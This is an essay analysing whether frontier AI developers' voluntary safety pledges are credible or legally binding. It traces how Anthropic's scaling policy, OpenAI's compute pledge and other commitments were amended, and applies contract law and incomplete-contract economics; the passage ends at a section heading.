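# Making AI developers' informal long-term safety commitments credible and binding

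## Safety promises by AI developers, and what makes a promise credible or binding

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many public promises about safety. These include promises to test new models for dangerous abilities, to hold a model back if the tests go badly, to spend computing power on safety research, and to put the public's interest ahead of their investors'. Most of these promises are in documents that the companies wrote and can change. How far outsiders can rely on them depends on contract law, company law and the incentives of the people in charge.

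A developer benefits from a promise of caution as soon as it makes one. AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks the conduct of AI companies, lists getting credit for good actions as one reason to announce them, and an announcement may also attract worried researchers or reassure legislators. The sacrifice comes later, when the developer has a finished model ready to sell and a rival has just released its own. Suppose the company would lose *c* by keeping the promise and *L* if it were known to have broken it, and that the chance of a breach becoming known is *p*. A company that considered only its own interest would keep the promise when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. The benefit of making the promise doesn't affect this decision, because the company has already received it.

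Some conscientious company leaders may keep an expensive promise simply because they made it, but outsiders have trouble telling which ones. Writing about the governance of AI companies in 2024, the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita said that character is "hardly legible from the outside".

### Four forms of promise

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company that aimed to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", with no need to earn a financial return. In this founding statement, its founders wrote mostly of aims and hopes. They were "hoping to grow" an institution that could put a good outcome for all above its own interest, and they would encourage researchers to publish. They worded very few sentences as promises, one of which was that OpenAI would share any patents with the world.

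Company policies read more like rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), or RSP, took effect on 19 September 2023. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic committed to pause scaling up its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safeguards. It also promised not to deploy a model of the third level unless thorough red-teaming, in which experts try to make the model do harm, found no risk of catastrophe. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls such promises if-then commitments: if a model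 can do a certain dangerous thing, then certain protections must be in place. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. By September 2024, three developers had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had announced that they would have similar ones by a 2025 summit in France.

A pledge to a government has a named recipient. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies undertook to set up robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports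 (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". In December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Some promises concern resources. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team to work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. This looks like the most exact promise of all because it contains a number, but according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the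 team never received anything close to that share.

### Credible and enforceable

People who ask whether safety promises are "binding" often conflate credibility with enforceability. A promise is credible when informed outsiders have reason to expect the promisor to keep it even when doing so requires sacrifice. It is enforceable when someone other than the promisor can have it upheld through a court order, damages or a penalty.

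A promise or custom can be credible even if no court can enforce it. George Washington left the American presidency after two terms, and no president served a third for well over a century, although the Constitution then set no limit. An observer in 1900 had good reason to expect the custom to hold, because politicians who tested it suffered politically. When Ulysses Grant sought a third term in 1880, for example, his party refused to nominate him. The custom lasted until Franklin Roosevelt won a third term in 1940. Americans then added the limit to the Constitution in 1951.

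A legally binding duty can still go unenforced if the only official able to enforce it does nothing. Directors of US nonprofits owe legal duties to the organisation's mission, but Tallarita points out that typically only a state attorney general can enforce them, and attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits. Donors, employees and members of the public usually lack standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim in court, even if they are certain that the directors have strayed from the mission. Tallarita counted this among the limits of the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against the company in 2024.

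Enforceability usually makes a promise more credible because it raises *L*, but only to the extent that the enforcer is likely to act. By calling the accord "morally binding", Trump in effect conceded that no court would enforce it. Its credibility therefore depends on what else the signatories would lose by ignoring it.

### When a statement becomes a contract

A contract is the most familiar way to make a private promise enforceable. It requires an offer, an acceptance, something given in exchange (which lawyers call consideration), and terms definite enough for a court to apply. *What Defines a Contract?*, a guide from the University of Texas at San Antonio, explains that a "letter of intent" with all these elements is a contract despite its name, so a "policy" or a "commitment" could be one too. But most published safety pledges lack at least one element, and many lack all four.

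The Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, defines an offer as a "manifestation of willingness to enter into a bargain", made so that another person may fairly understand that saying yes will close the deal. SAALCK's *The Agreement*, a textbook chapter, concludes from this definition that an offer must be intended, communicated and definite. Most advertising doesn't meet this standard and counts only as an invitation for others to make offers, according to Lumen Learning's teaching material. A safety pledge on a company's website is even further from being an offer, because it doesn't invite anyone to agree to anything and so leaves nothing to accept.

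Developers also usually receive nothing in return for their safety promises. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared in response to the British government, Anthropic described its RSP as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting". A customer or employee might argue that the policy was part of their deal with Anthropic, but would have to show that the company offered it as such. The 2026 accord is closer to a bargain because both the companies and the government signed it. However, the steps that Rugaber and colleagues list are all for the companies to take, and the text leaves the government free to turn them into law later.

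The more specific pledges fail because they are not definite enough. According to LA Litigation Lawyers' *Elements of Contract Formation in 50 States (Plus D.C.)*, California courts will enforce a contract if they can tell what each party owes and whether it has performed. A judge would have trouble determining either from OpenAI's 20% pledge. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of four years, 5% in each, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The first reading comes to 80% of what the July 2023 stock of chips could do in a year, and the second to 20%. On the third reading, nobody could have proved a breach before the summer of 2026. The voluntary commitments that AI companies gave the White House in July 2023 have a different gap. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* observes that the companies promised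 red-teaming without stating how the results would affect the decision to deploy. A company could therefore find a model dangerous in testing and release it without breaking its promise.

American courts have met the same problem with privacy policies, which, like safety policies, are public, general and written by the company alone. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave NASA three months of passenger records for security research. Passengers sued, arguing that the privacy policy on the airline's website was a contract and that the airline had broken it. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines Corporations*, Hovland (2004), a federal judge in North Dakota, dismissed the claim because broad statements of company policy do not generally give rise to contract claims, none of the passengers claimed to have read or relied on the policy, and they had not shown any loss that contract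 law would compensate. The ruling has limited weight as a precedent because the passengers had not defended the contract argument and were already trying to drop it. A California judge reached a similar result over a data breach at Delta Air Lines, according to Manatt's *Court Holds Delta’s Privacy Policy Isn’t a Contract*, although a federal statute that displaces many claims against airlines was also an obstacle in that case.

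Hovland's third ground is a particular problem for safety pledges. If a developer skips a promised test and the model turns out harmless, nobody has a loss to claim for, but if the model causes a catastrophe, damages come too late to help much.

### The sample pledge and the four tests

A single pledge of the if-then kind makes it easier to compare the ways of holding a developer to its word:

> "We will not deploy a model above capability threshold T until an outside assessor confirms that safeguards S work."

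T might be the ability to give a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and S might be filters that block such requests and security against theft of the model. The pledge is close to what Anthropic promised in 2023 for its third safety level, except that this one explicitly leaves the judgment to an outsider. Four tests show how far the pledge can be relied on.

1. **Who can change the promise?** A company that can amend its promise alone never has to break it.
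2. **Who can see a breach?** A breach that only insiders know about costs the company little.
3. **Who can enforce it?** Someone must have both the legal power to act and a reason to use it.
4. **What does a breach cost?** The cost may be damages, a fine, lost customers or departing staff, and it has to exceed what the company gains by breaking its word.

In the terms used earlier, the second test concerns *p*, and the third and fourth concern *L*. The first test can make both *p* and *L* irrelevant, because after an amendment there may be no breach to discover.

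If a developer posts the sample pledge on its blog and does nothing else, it can change the pledge at any time, without notice or anyone else's agreement. It can raise T, weaken S, choose a more lenient assessor or delete the post. Even the RSP, which has a formal amendment process, was open to revision from the start. Anthropic wrote that it would update the document periodically, and version 3.1, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 2 April 2026 after at least four earlier versions. Some revisions improve such a document, but readers of the original post have no say in whether the next one will.

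The public would have trouble detecting a breach, because it can see that a model has been released but not whether the model crossed T or whether any assessor approved it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, using only what the companies had disclosed, and the average score was 53%. On protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft, 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those companies may have had poor security and others may have had good security but not disclosed it, which is why the study calls for disclosures that outsiders can verify. Where companies stay silent, the public depends on leaks. Kahn's account of the missing compute came from about half a dozen people who would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

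Nobody can enforce the blog post as a contract, because it contains no offer, requires nothing in exchange, and does not define T and S. If the developer breaks the pledge and the news gets out, it will suffer some embarrassment and perhaps lose a few employees and customers. The pledge fails the first three tests, and on the fourth it has only the company's reputation behind it.

### Promises that fall due years later

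Most commercial promises fall due within weeks or months, while the people who made them are still in their jobs and the market has changed little. A pledge about models above a given threshold falls due only when such a model exists, which may be years away. Changes in the meantime often make the promise harder to keep without making the consequences of breaking it worse.

Staff turnover can weaken a promise, because someone who inherits it may never have believed in it and may have a budget to protect from it. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team with the 20% pledge, both left within a year of the announcement. Sources told Kahn that when Sutskever left, the team lost the only member with enough influence inside the company to argue successfully for its compute.

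A developer's owners can also change. OpenAI's founders described an organisation free of financial obligations, but when they found they needed billions of dollars for computing, they created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company whose investors could earn a limited return. Tallarita notes that investors seldom provide such large sums without asking for control rights. Those rights give them a say in whether the company honours promises they never made.

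AI changes in ways that a developer making a promise cannot foresee. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that its higher safety levels concerned systems nobody had yet built, and that safeguards fixed in advance would "almost certainly not stand the test of time". It therefore promised to define the tests for each level before training models of the level below. This is sensible, but it means that the company writes its strictest terms late, when it can already see how burdensome they will be.

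Competitors may matter most to whether a developer keeps its promises. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait three months for an assessor's report, while one that has fallen behind may lose its customers in that time. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. The 2026 version has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". AI Lab Watch suggests that when a precaution is costly and does little good unless everyone takes it, a developer should promise to take it if all the other leading developers do too, and should explain what assurance from them it would accept.

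## What happened to the promises made since 2023

Anthropic's RSP is the easiest promise to track because the company keeps the old versions online with a log of changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list of versions on 2 December.

### The pause, from 2023 to 2026

The promise to pause was central to the first version. In its statement for the British government, Anthropic called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop training, and said it expected its rules for third-level models to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. It allowed itself one exception, which was that it might loosen the rules substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state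 building AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would make its case in public as far as possible.

Anthropic also kept the power to rewrite the whole document. Under its current rule, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) propose changes, which are then "approved by the Board in consultation with the LTBT", the trust that elects a majority of the board. The board must consult the trust, but the trust cannot veto changes. This rule has hardly changed since 2023. It also doesn't require advance notice to outsiders, so Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect.

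Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception, though it looked as firm as the first version. It described the RSP as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, points to a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that it would then press the US government to regulate. The new exception was much more likely to apply than the earlier one for a rogue state on the brink of causing a catastrophe, since anyone in the industry could foresee a careless competitor in 2024.

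Anthropic loosened several testing rules at the same time. Reviewing its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would not have known about the delay if the company had kept quiet. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the deadline to six months. It said the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, which is plausible.

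In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter third-level safeguards for the first time, shortly after changing two of its commitments. On 31 March it had withdrawn its promise to define each safety level in advance, saying that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, although the same version of its policy added some thresholds beyond the third level. On 14 May it narrowed the third-level security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state.

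Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic separated the safeguards it would adopt whatever its competitors did from those it recommended to the whole industry, and wrote of the second group that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept the safeguards already in place but dropped its promise to pause whenever safety measures fell behind, except in certain situations that depend on what competitors are doing.

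### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for amending the promise was a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to build safeguards and the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic conceded in the same passage that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it was amending the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

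In the post announcing the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons from experience. It had expected thresholds to work like tripwires, but found that passing the quick tests for biological knowledge didn't prove its models were dangerous. Longer studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some of the safeguards that higher levels might need were beyond any single company. RAND, a research institute that grades the security of AI models on a five-step scale, has described the top step as "currently not possible".

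Another of Anthropic's justifications, according to Williams and Freund, concerned incentives. If declaring that a model has crossed a threshold would trigger a ruinously expensive safeguard or a halt, the people who interpret the test results have a reason to find that it hasn't. The argument is a good one, but it applies to every if-then promise whose maker also judges whether the condition has been met. Removing the promised response is only one remedy. Another is to have someone else make that judgment, as the sample pledge does.

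Many people felt that Anthropic had misled them. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company had made the commitment look more binding than it was, and they agree that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it. Staff had contributed to the impression. In October 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger published an essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right". Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has since described the change as a move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause. Others dispute the word "implied", and the 2023 text supports them. Its numbered commitments include the statement "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the security measures in place.

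Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, then came to see it more favourably. As they describe it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it on paper and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly and offered something else. They prefer the third course. In place of the promise, Anthropic offered a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, and Risk Reports every three to six months on how dangerous its models are. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself, and that companies which copied the RSP will now copy the retreat without the added disclosure. They also point out that a company which blames a collective action problem should be lobbying harder for regulation than Anthropic was. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they considered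 the rewrite a smaller loss than it seemed.

### A threshold that kept moving

The RSP's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how much can depend on a definition. Such AI might make every other danger arrive sooner. From March 2025 the RSP had two versions of this threshold. The lower was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower threshold in version 3.0 of the RSP. The remaining threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

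Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the rate of progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the second and gave an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less than that, so the reading Anthropic chose sets a higher bar. Anthropic said it had always meant this.

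In version 3.4, of July 2026, Anthropic dealt with another ambiguity. Version 3.1 had compared the pace of progress with what it would have been without AI's help. By that measure, AI doubles the pace if progress would otherwise have slowed to half its old speed and AI's help keeps it at the old speed. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect a runaway one. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

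None of these redefinitions put the threshold out of reach for long. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it had "met this threshold", based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model had met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the company's unpublished data and concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

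Crossing the threshold now commits Anthropic to security research projects, fuller records of its own AI development and more reporting. Security strong enough to stop the best-equipped thieves, roughly level 4 on RAND's scale, is among the recommendations to the industry. Anthropic reached the threshold less than nine months after it reduced the commitments that crossing it triggers.

On 30 November, however, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports a delay in training as well. Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls the company's recent steps "voluntary and unilateral"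 and argues that pausing AI development altogether would be neither feasible nor desirable. The pause is real restraint, but Anthropic alone decides when it ends. Anthropic's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so holding back may harm a developer less than the collective action argument assumes. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and nobody knows yet what rivals will do with the time.

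### The White House commitments, scored

The commitments that AI companies gave the White House from July 2023 came with no log of changes and no one to check whether the companies kept them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, such as whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 16 companies, they searched for evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%. All four settled the rest together.

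OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta had 67% each, and Apple came last with 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 45%. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had much less time. The gap between the first two groups is harder to explain by time, because both had more than 15 months. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* hypothesizes that the early signatories had promised things closer to what they were already doing.

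The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir, a data analytics company, gets no marks or full marks. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, or that their red-teaming covered all the risks the commitments named. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but such reports also serve as advertising. The 92% average for marking AI-generated sound and images is inflated because companies that made no such models got full marks.

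The scores depend on disclosure, and even a full mark can mislead. For example, a company gets its point for protecting children even if some of its other products make abuse harder to detect. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise. According to the scores, companies disclosed most where disclosure helped sell the product, and least where keeping the promise meant paying for something customers never see.

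### OpenAI's computing power, Google's weapons and Seoul

OpenAI never announced that it was withdrawing its pledge of 20% of its computing power. When Jan Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI dissolved it that week. US senators asked the company that summer whether it would honour the pledge. Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied in a public post that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". The original pledge had been for a single research problem, whereas the new version could cover work OpenAI had to do in any case, such as filtering ChatGPT's output.

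Google made an older and simpler pledge in June 2018, after thousands of employees had protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles that listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons. On 4 February 2025 Google published new principles without the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that day that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that they thought democracies should lead. The president of the Alphabet Workers Union objected that Google had consulted neither its employees nor the public. Pichai had said in 2018 that the company would adapt its approach as it learned, but few readers would have taken this to apply to the list.

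In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks by the French summit of February 2025. The frameworks had to include thresholds for intolerable risk, and the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. About ten of the sixteen had published something by the deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI produced only a draft and promised a revised version within three months, but took six. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies besides Anthropic with such frameworks by March 2026, so the promise to publish did change industry practice.

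A breach of the promise to hold back a dangerous model is almost impossible to prove, because each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, since it lets the company go ahead despite high risk if its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust accept that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. The clearest accusation of a breach concerns transparency. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published its safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring the commitments.

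### Promises that companies kept

Anthropic's third-level safeguards are the best example of a developer keeping a demanding promise. The company built filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and tightened its security because its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to. It activated the safeguards in May 2025, while still unsure whether its models had reached the threshold that required them. The company says the cost was reasonable.

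Anthropic has also kept several smaller promises. In late 2025 it promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for each future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and in February 2026 it published one for the next model. Its *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, is one of the regular reports it promised in version 3.0. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, almost three months before the target date, the company built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards. Amodei reports that outside evaluators with employee-like access have started work, as he promised in the autumn. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei has also claimed credit for restraint that no rule required, such as holding back the model Mythos for four months.

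Most of these promises came due within about a year, while the people who made them were still in charge, and required work that a company could do alone. None required a company to stop selling its best model while a competitor sold a better one.

### How the promises weakened

| Way of weakening | Cases |
|---|---|
| Amendment before the trigger | Anthropic's pause; its promise to define each safety level in advance; Google's weapons pledge |
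| Redefined thresholds or terms | Anthropic's thresholds for AI research; OpenAI's 20%, once it meant safety in general |
| Exceptions | Anthropic's 2024 clause about less careful developers |
| Silent lapse | OpenAI's 20%, before the senators asked |
| Departure of the people who cared | OpenAI's 20%, after its team's two leaders left |

A revision is honest if the company announces it, gives its real reasons and makes it before the promise falls due. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP meets that standard. Anthropic followed its own amendment rule and explained at length what it was giving up. Critics who call the revision a betrayal still have a serious argument. Anthropic knew it had rivals when it wrote the first policy in 2023, and a promise to pause matters most when pausing means falling behind. A company that withdraws such a promise because rivals might not pause has shown that the promise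 was always conditional, whatever its staff believed when they repeated it.

Google also revised its commitments publicly, though "revision" understates the change, since it deleted a promise never to do something. Anthropic's promise to define safety levels in advance is harder to classify. Anthropic withdrew it weeks before activating its third-level safeguards, but the same version included new thresholds that supplied part of what it had promised.

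OpenAI appears to have broken its 20% pledge. It gave the team far less computing power than the team had understood it would get, if Kahn's sources are right, and then restated the pledge in terms that were easier to meet. OpenAI has not accepted that description. On the most generous reading, it has until July 2027 to supply the computing power, but the team meant to use it no longer exists. The only breach any of these companies has plainly admitted is Anthropic's, which involved tests that were three days late and a few other lapses in method.

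Redefining a commitment is the hardest kind of change for outsiders to judge. Each change to the AI research threshold came with a sensible explanation, and the two in 2026 that clarified its meaning both made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic declared in November that it had reached the threshold anyway, which is good evidence that it was not simply raising the threshold to avoid reaching it. Checking this in July would have required the company's internal data, which METR had but the public did not.

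## Why a safety promise cannot specify everything: incomplete contracts

Nearly all long-term agreements share the difficulty Anthropic had in wording one threshold. An incomplete contract does not settle what the parties must do in every situation that may arise. Lawyers have long known that real contracts are incomplete, but until the 1980s economists' formal models assumed that contracts covered everything. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart (2017) recalls how he and Sanford Grossman dropped that assumption in the summer of 1983 and asked who has the right to decide matters the contract leaves out.

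### Who decides in the gaps

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, a 1986 paper by Grossman and Hart, divides the rights over an asset into specific rights, which a contract lists, and residual control rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as holding the residual control rights, so the owner decides whatever the contract leaves open.

Hart's example is a power plant built beside a coal mine. The two sign a long contract on the quantity, quality and price of coal. Ten years later the ash content of the coal turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't cover it. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig and more expensive to burn, so the mine supplies it, as the contract allows. The mine can also demand a high price for switching, because bringing coal from anywhere else would be very expensive for the plant. Economists call this hold-up. The plant could have protected itself by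 buying the mine, since an owner can order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refuses. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, emphasized the power to dismiss: an owner can fire workers selectively, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. But buying the mine also gives its manager less reason to look for new ideas, since the manager would need permission to try them and might have to share the gains.

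A developer that makes a safety pledge is in the same position as the mine. The developer owns the model, the chips and the test results, so it decides whatever the pledge doesn't settle. Others may already have acted on the pledge. A researcher may have turned down other jobs because of it, and a legislator may have put off a bill.

The developer can exploit the gaps without breaking its word. Hart describes work with Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny on private prisons, whose contracts with American governments set detailed terms for food, hygiene and health care but too few for the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. Similarly, a developer that has promised "adequate safeguards" can run every test it listed but save money by using less skilled testers. Hart thinks competition may restrain such savings in schools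 and hospitals, where a drop in quality drives customers away, but not in prisons. AI safety looks more like the prisons, because customers notice a slow chatbot but the victims of a safety failure, such as a biological weapon the company helped to make, may never have been its customers.

### What the parties know and what a court can verify

Contracts have gaps because the parties cannot foresee every event, and also because they cannot always prove which event occurred. Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, pointed out that the parties may be unable to describe future situations in enough detail for a court to verify later which one had occurred. A fact is observable if the parties know it, and verifiable if they could prove it to a court or another outside judge. Maskin, in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, sets out the standard models,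 in which the buyer and seller both know the good's value to the buyer and its cost to the seller, but whoever enforces the contract cannot check either figure.

Safety promises usually start from a worse position, because only one side observes the facts. A developer's engineers may know that a filter is failing when the public does not. Even the engineers don't know some things, such as whether safeguards would survive an attack nobody has thought of. The sample pledge involves facts of all these kinds.

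| Words of the sample pledge | What an outsider could prove | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| "We" | Which company made the pledge | Whether a partner that releases the model counts |
| "will not deploy" | The date of a public release | Use inside the company, or by a few chosen customers |
| "a model above capability threshold T" | The score on a named test, run in a set way | Whether the score reflects what the model can do |
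| "an outside assessor" | Who owns and pays the assessor | Whether the assessor's judgment is independent |
| "confirms" | A signed and dated statement | How hard the assessor looked |
| "safeguards S" | Whether the listed measures exist | Whether a substitute is as good |
| "work" | The result of an agreed trial attack | Whether other attacks would succeed |

"Confirms" is the most useful word in the pledge because it replaces something nobody can prove to a judge, that safeguards work, with something anyone can prove, that an assessor signed a statement saying so. But this leaves discretion with the assessor, who has the residual right to decide what "work" means and can use it to hold up the developer. If only one assessor is qualified, it can set its own fee in the week before a launch. Hart's power plant could avoid depending on one mine by building at an equal distance from several.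 A developer could likewise approve several assessors, but it could then pick the most lenient, so someone other than the developer would have to choose among them.

If the pledge required only "adequate safeguards", an outsider could prove little more than that the company had some safeguards. Scott notes in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts* that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did, and concludes that legal enforcement alone cannot secure everything that cooperation could achieve.

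### A pledge worth 3 and a pause that costs 10

Even if every word of a pledge is clear, the developer may later have an incentive to amend it. Suppose making the pledge brings the developer goodwill and recruits worth 3, but it would lose 10 by pausing if a model crossed the threshold. If the chance of that is one in five, a pledge the developer will certainly keep has an expected value of 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1, so it is worth making. But when a model does cross the threshold, the developer already has the 3 and can still avoid the loss of 10. If it would lose little by amending the pledge, it is better off doing that than pausing.

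Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this problem, time inconsistency, in their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion*. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. Once the houses exist, the government's best option is to protect them. People foresee this, so they build. This happens even though the government is benevolent and nothing has surprised it. Good intentions alone would not ensure that a developer keeps a safety pledge either, because once a rival has caught up, even a conscientious developer may conclude that a pause no longer does any good.

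If people trust an amendable pledge, the developer gains 3 and never bears the loss of 10. If they expect the developer to amend it, the developer gains nothing. A binding pledge is worth 1 with either audience. The developer therefore prefers an amendable pledge when people are trusting and a binding one when they are sceptical, so outsiders who praise promises that a company can rewrite remove its reason to offer anything firmer. Once the chance of a trigger exceeds 30%, the expected loss from a binding pledge is greater than the gain, so a purely self-interested company will bind itself, if at all, only while a trigger seems unlikely.

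A developer may amend a promise because it has learned something, rather than because of time inconsistency. One way to tell is whether the company already knew its reason for amending when it made the promise. Anthropic's 2026 revision gives reasons of both kinds. The company already knew about competitors when it made the promise, but it learned only later that the biology tests were inconclusive.

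The result also depends on who is allowed to amend the pledge. Suppose management owns a tenth of the shares and outside investors own the rest. We can then compare a pause that prevents public harm valued at 4 with one that prevents public harm valued at 40.

| Who may amend | Its share of the 10 | If the pause averts harm of 4 | If the pause averts harm of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 | Amends, unless breaking its word costs it more than 1 | The same |
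| Investors | 9 | Amend, which avoids a net loss of 6 | Amend, at a net loss of 30 |
| A body without equity | 0 | Keeps the pause, at a net loss of 6 | Keeps the pause, for a net gain of 30 |

Management is the least predictable of the three. A chief executive who would feel ashamed to break a promise may accept a personal loss of 1, while one who most wants to be first will not. Investors have more at stake and never made the promise. The body without equity is reliable because it loses nothing from a pause, but for the same reason it will insist on pauses that aren't worthwhile. In practice, its members may want reappointment or fear that a weakened company can do less good, so their actual loss may be greater than the zero in the table.

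### Renegotiation

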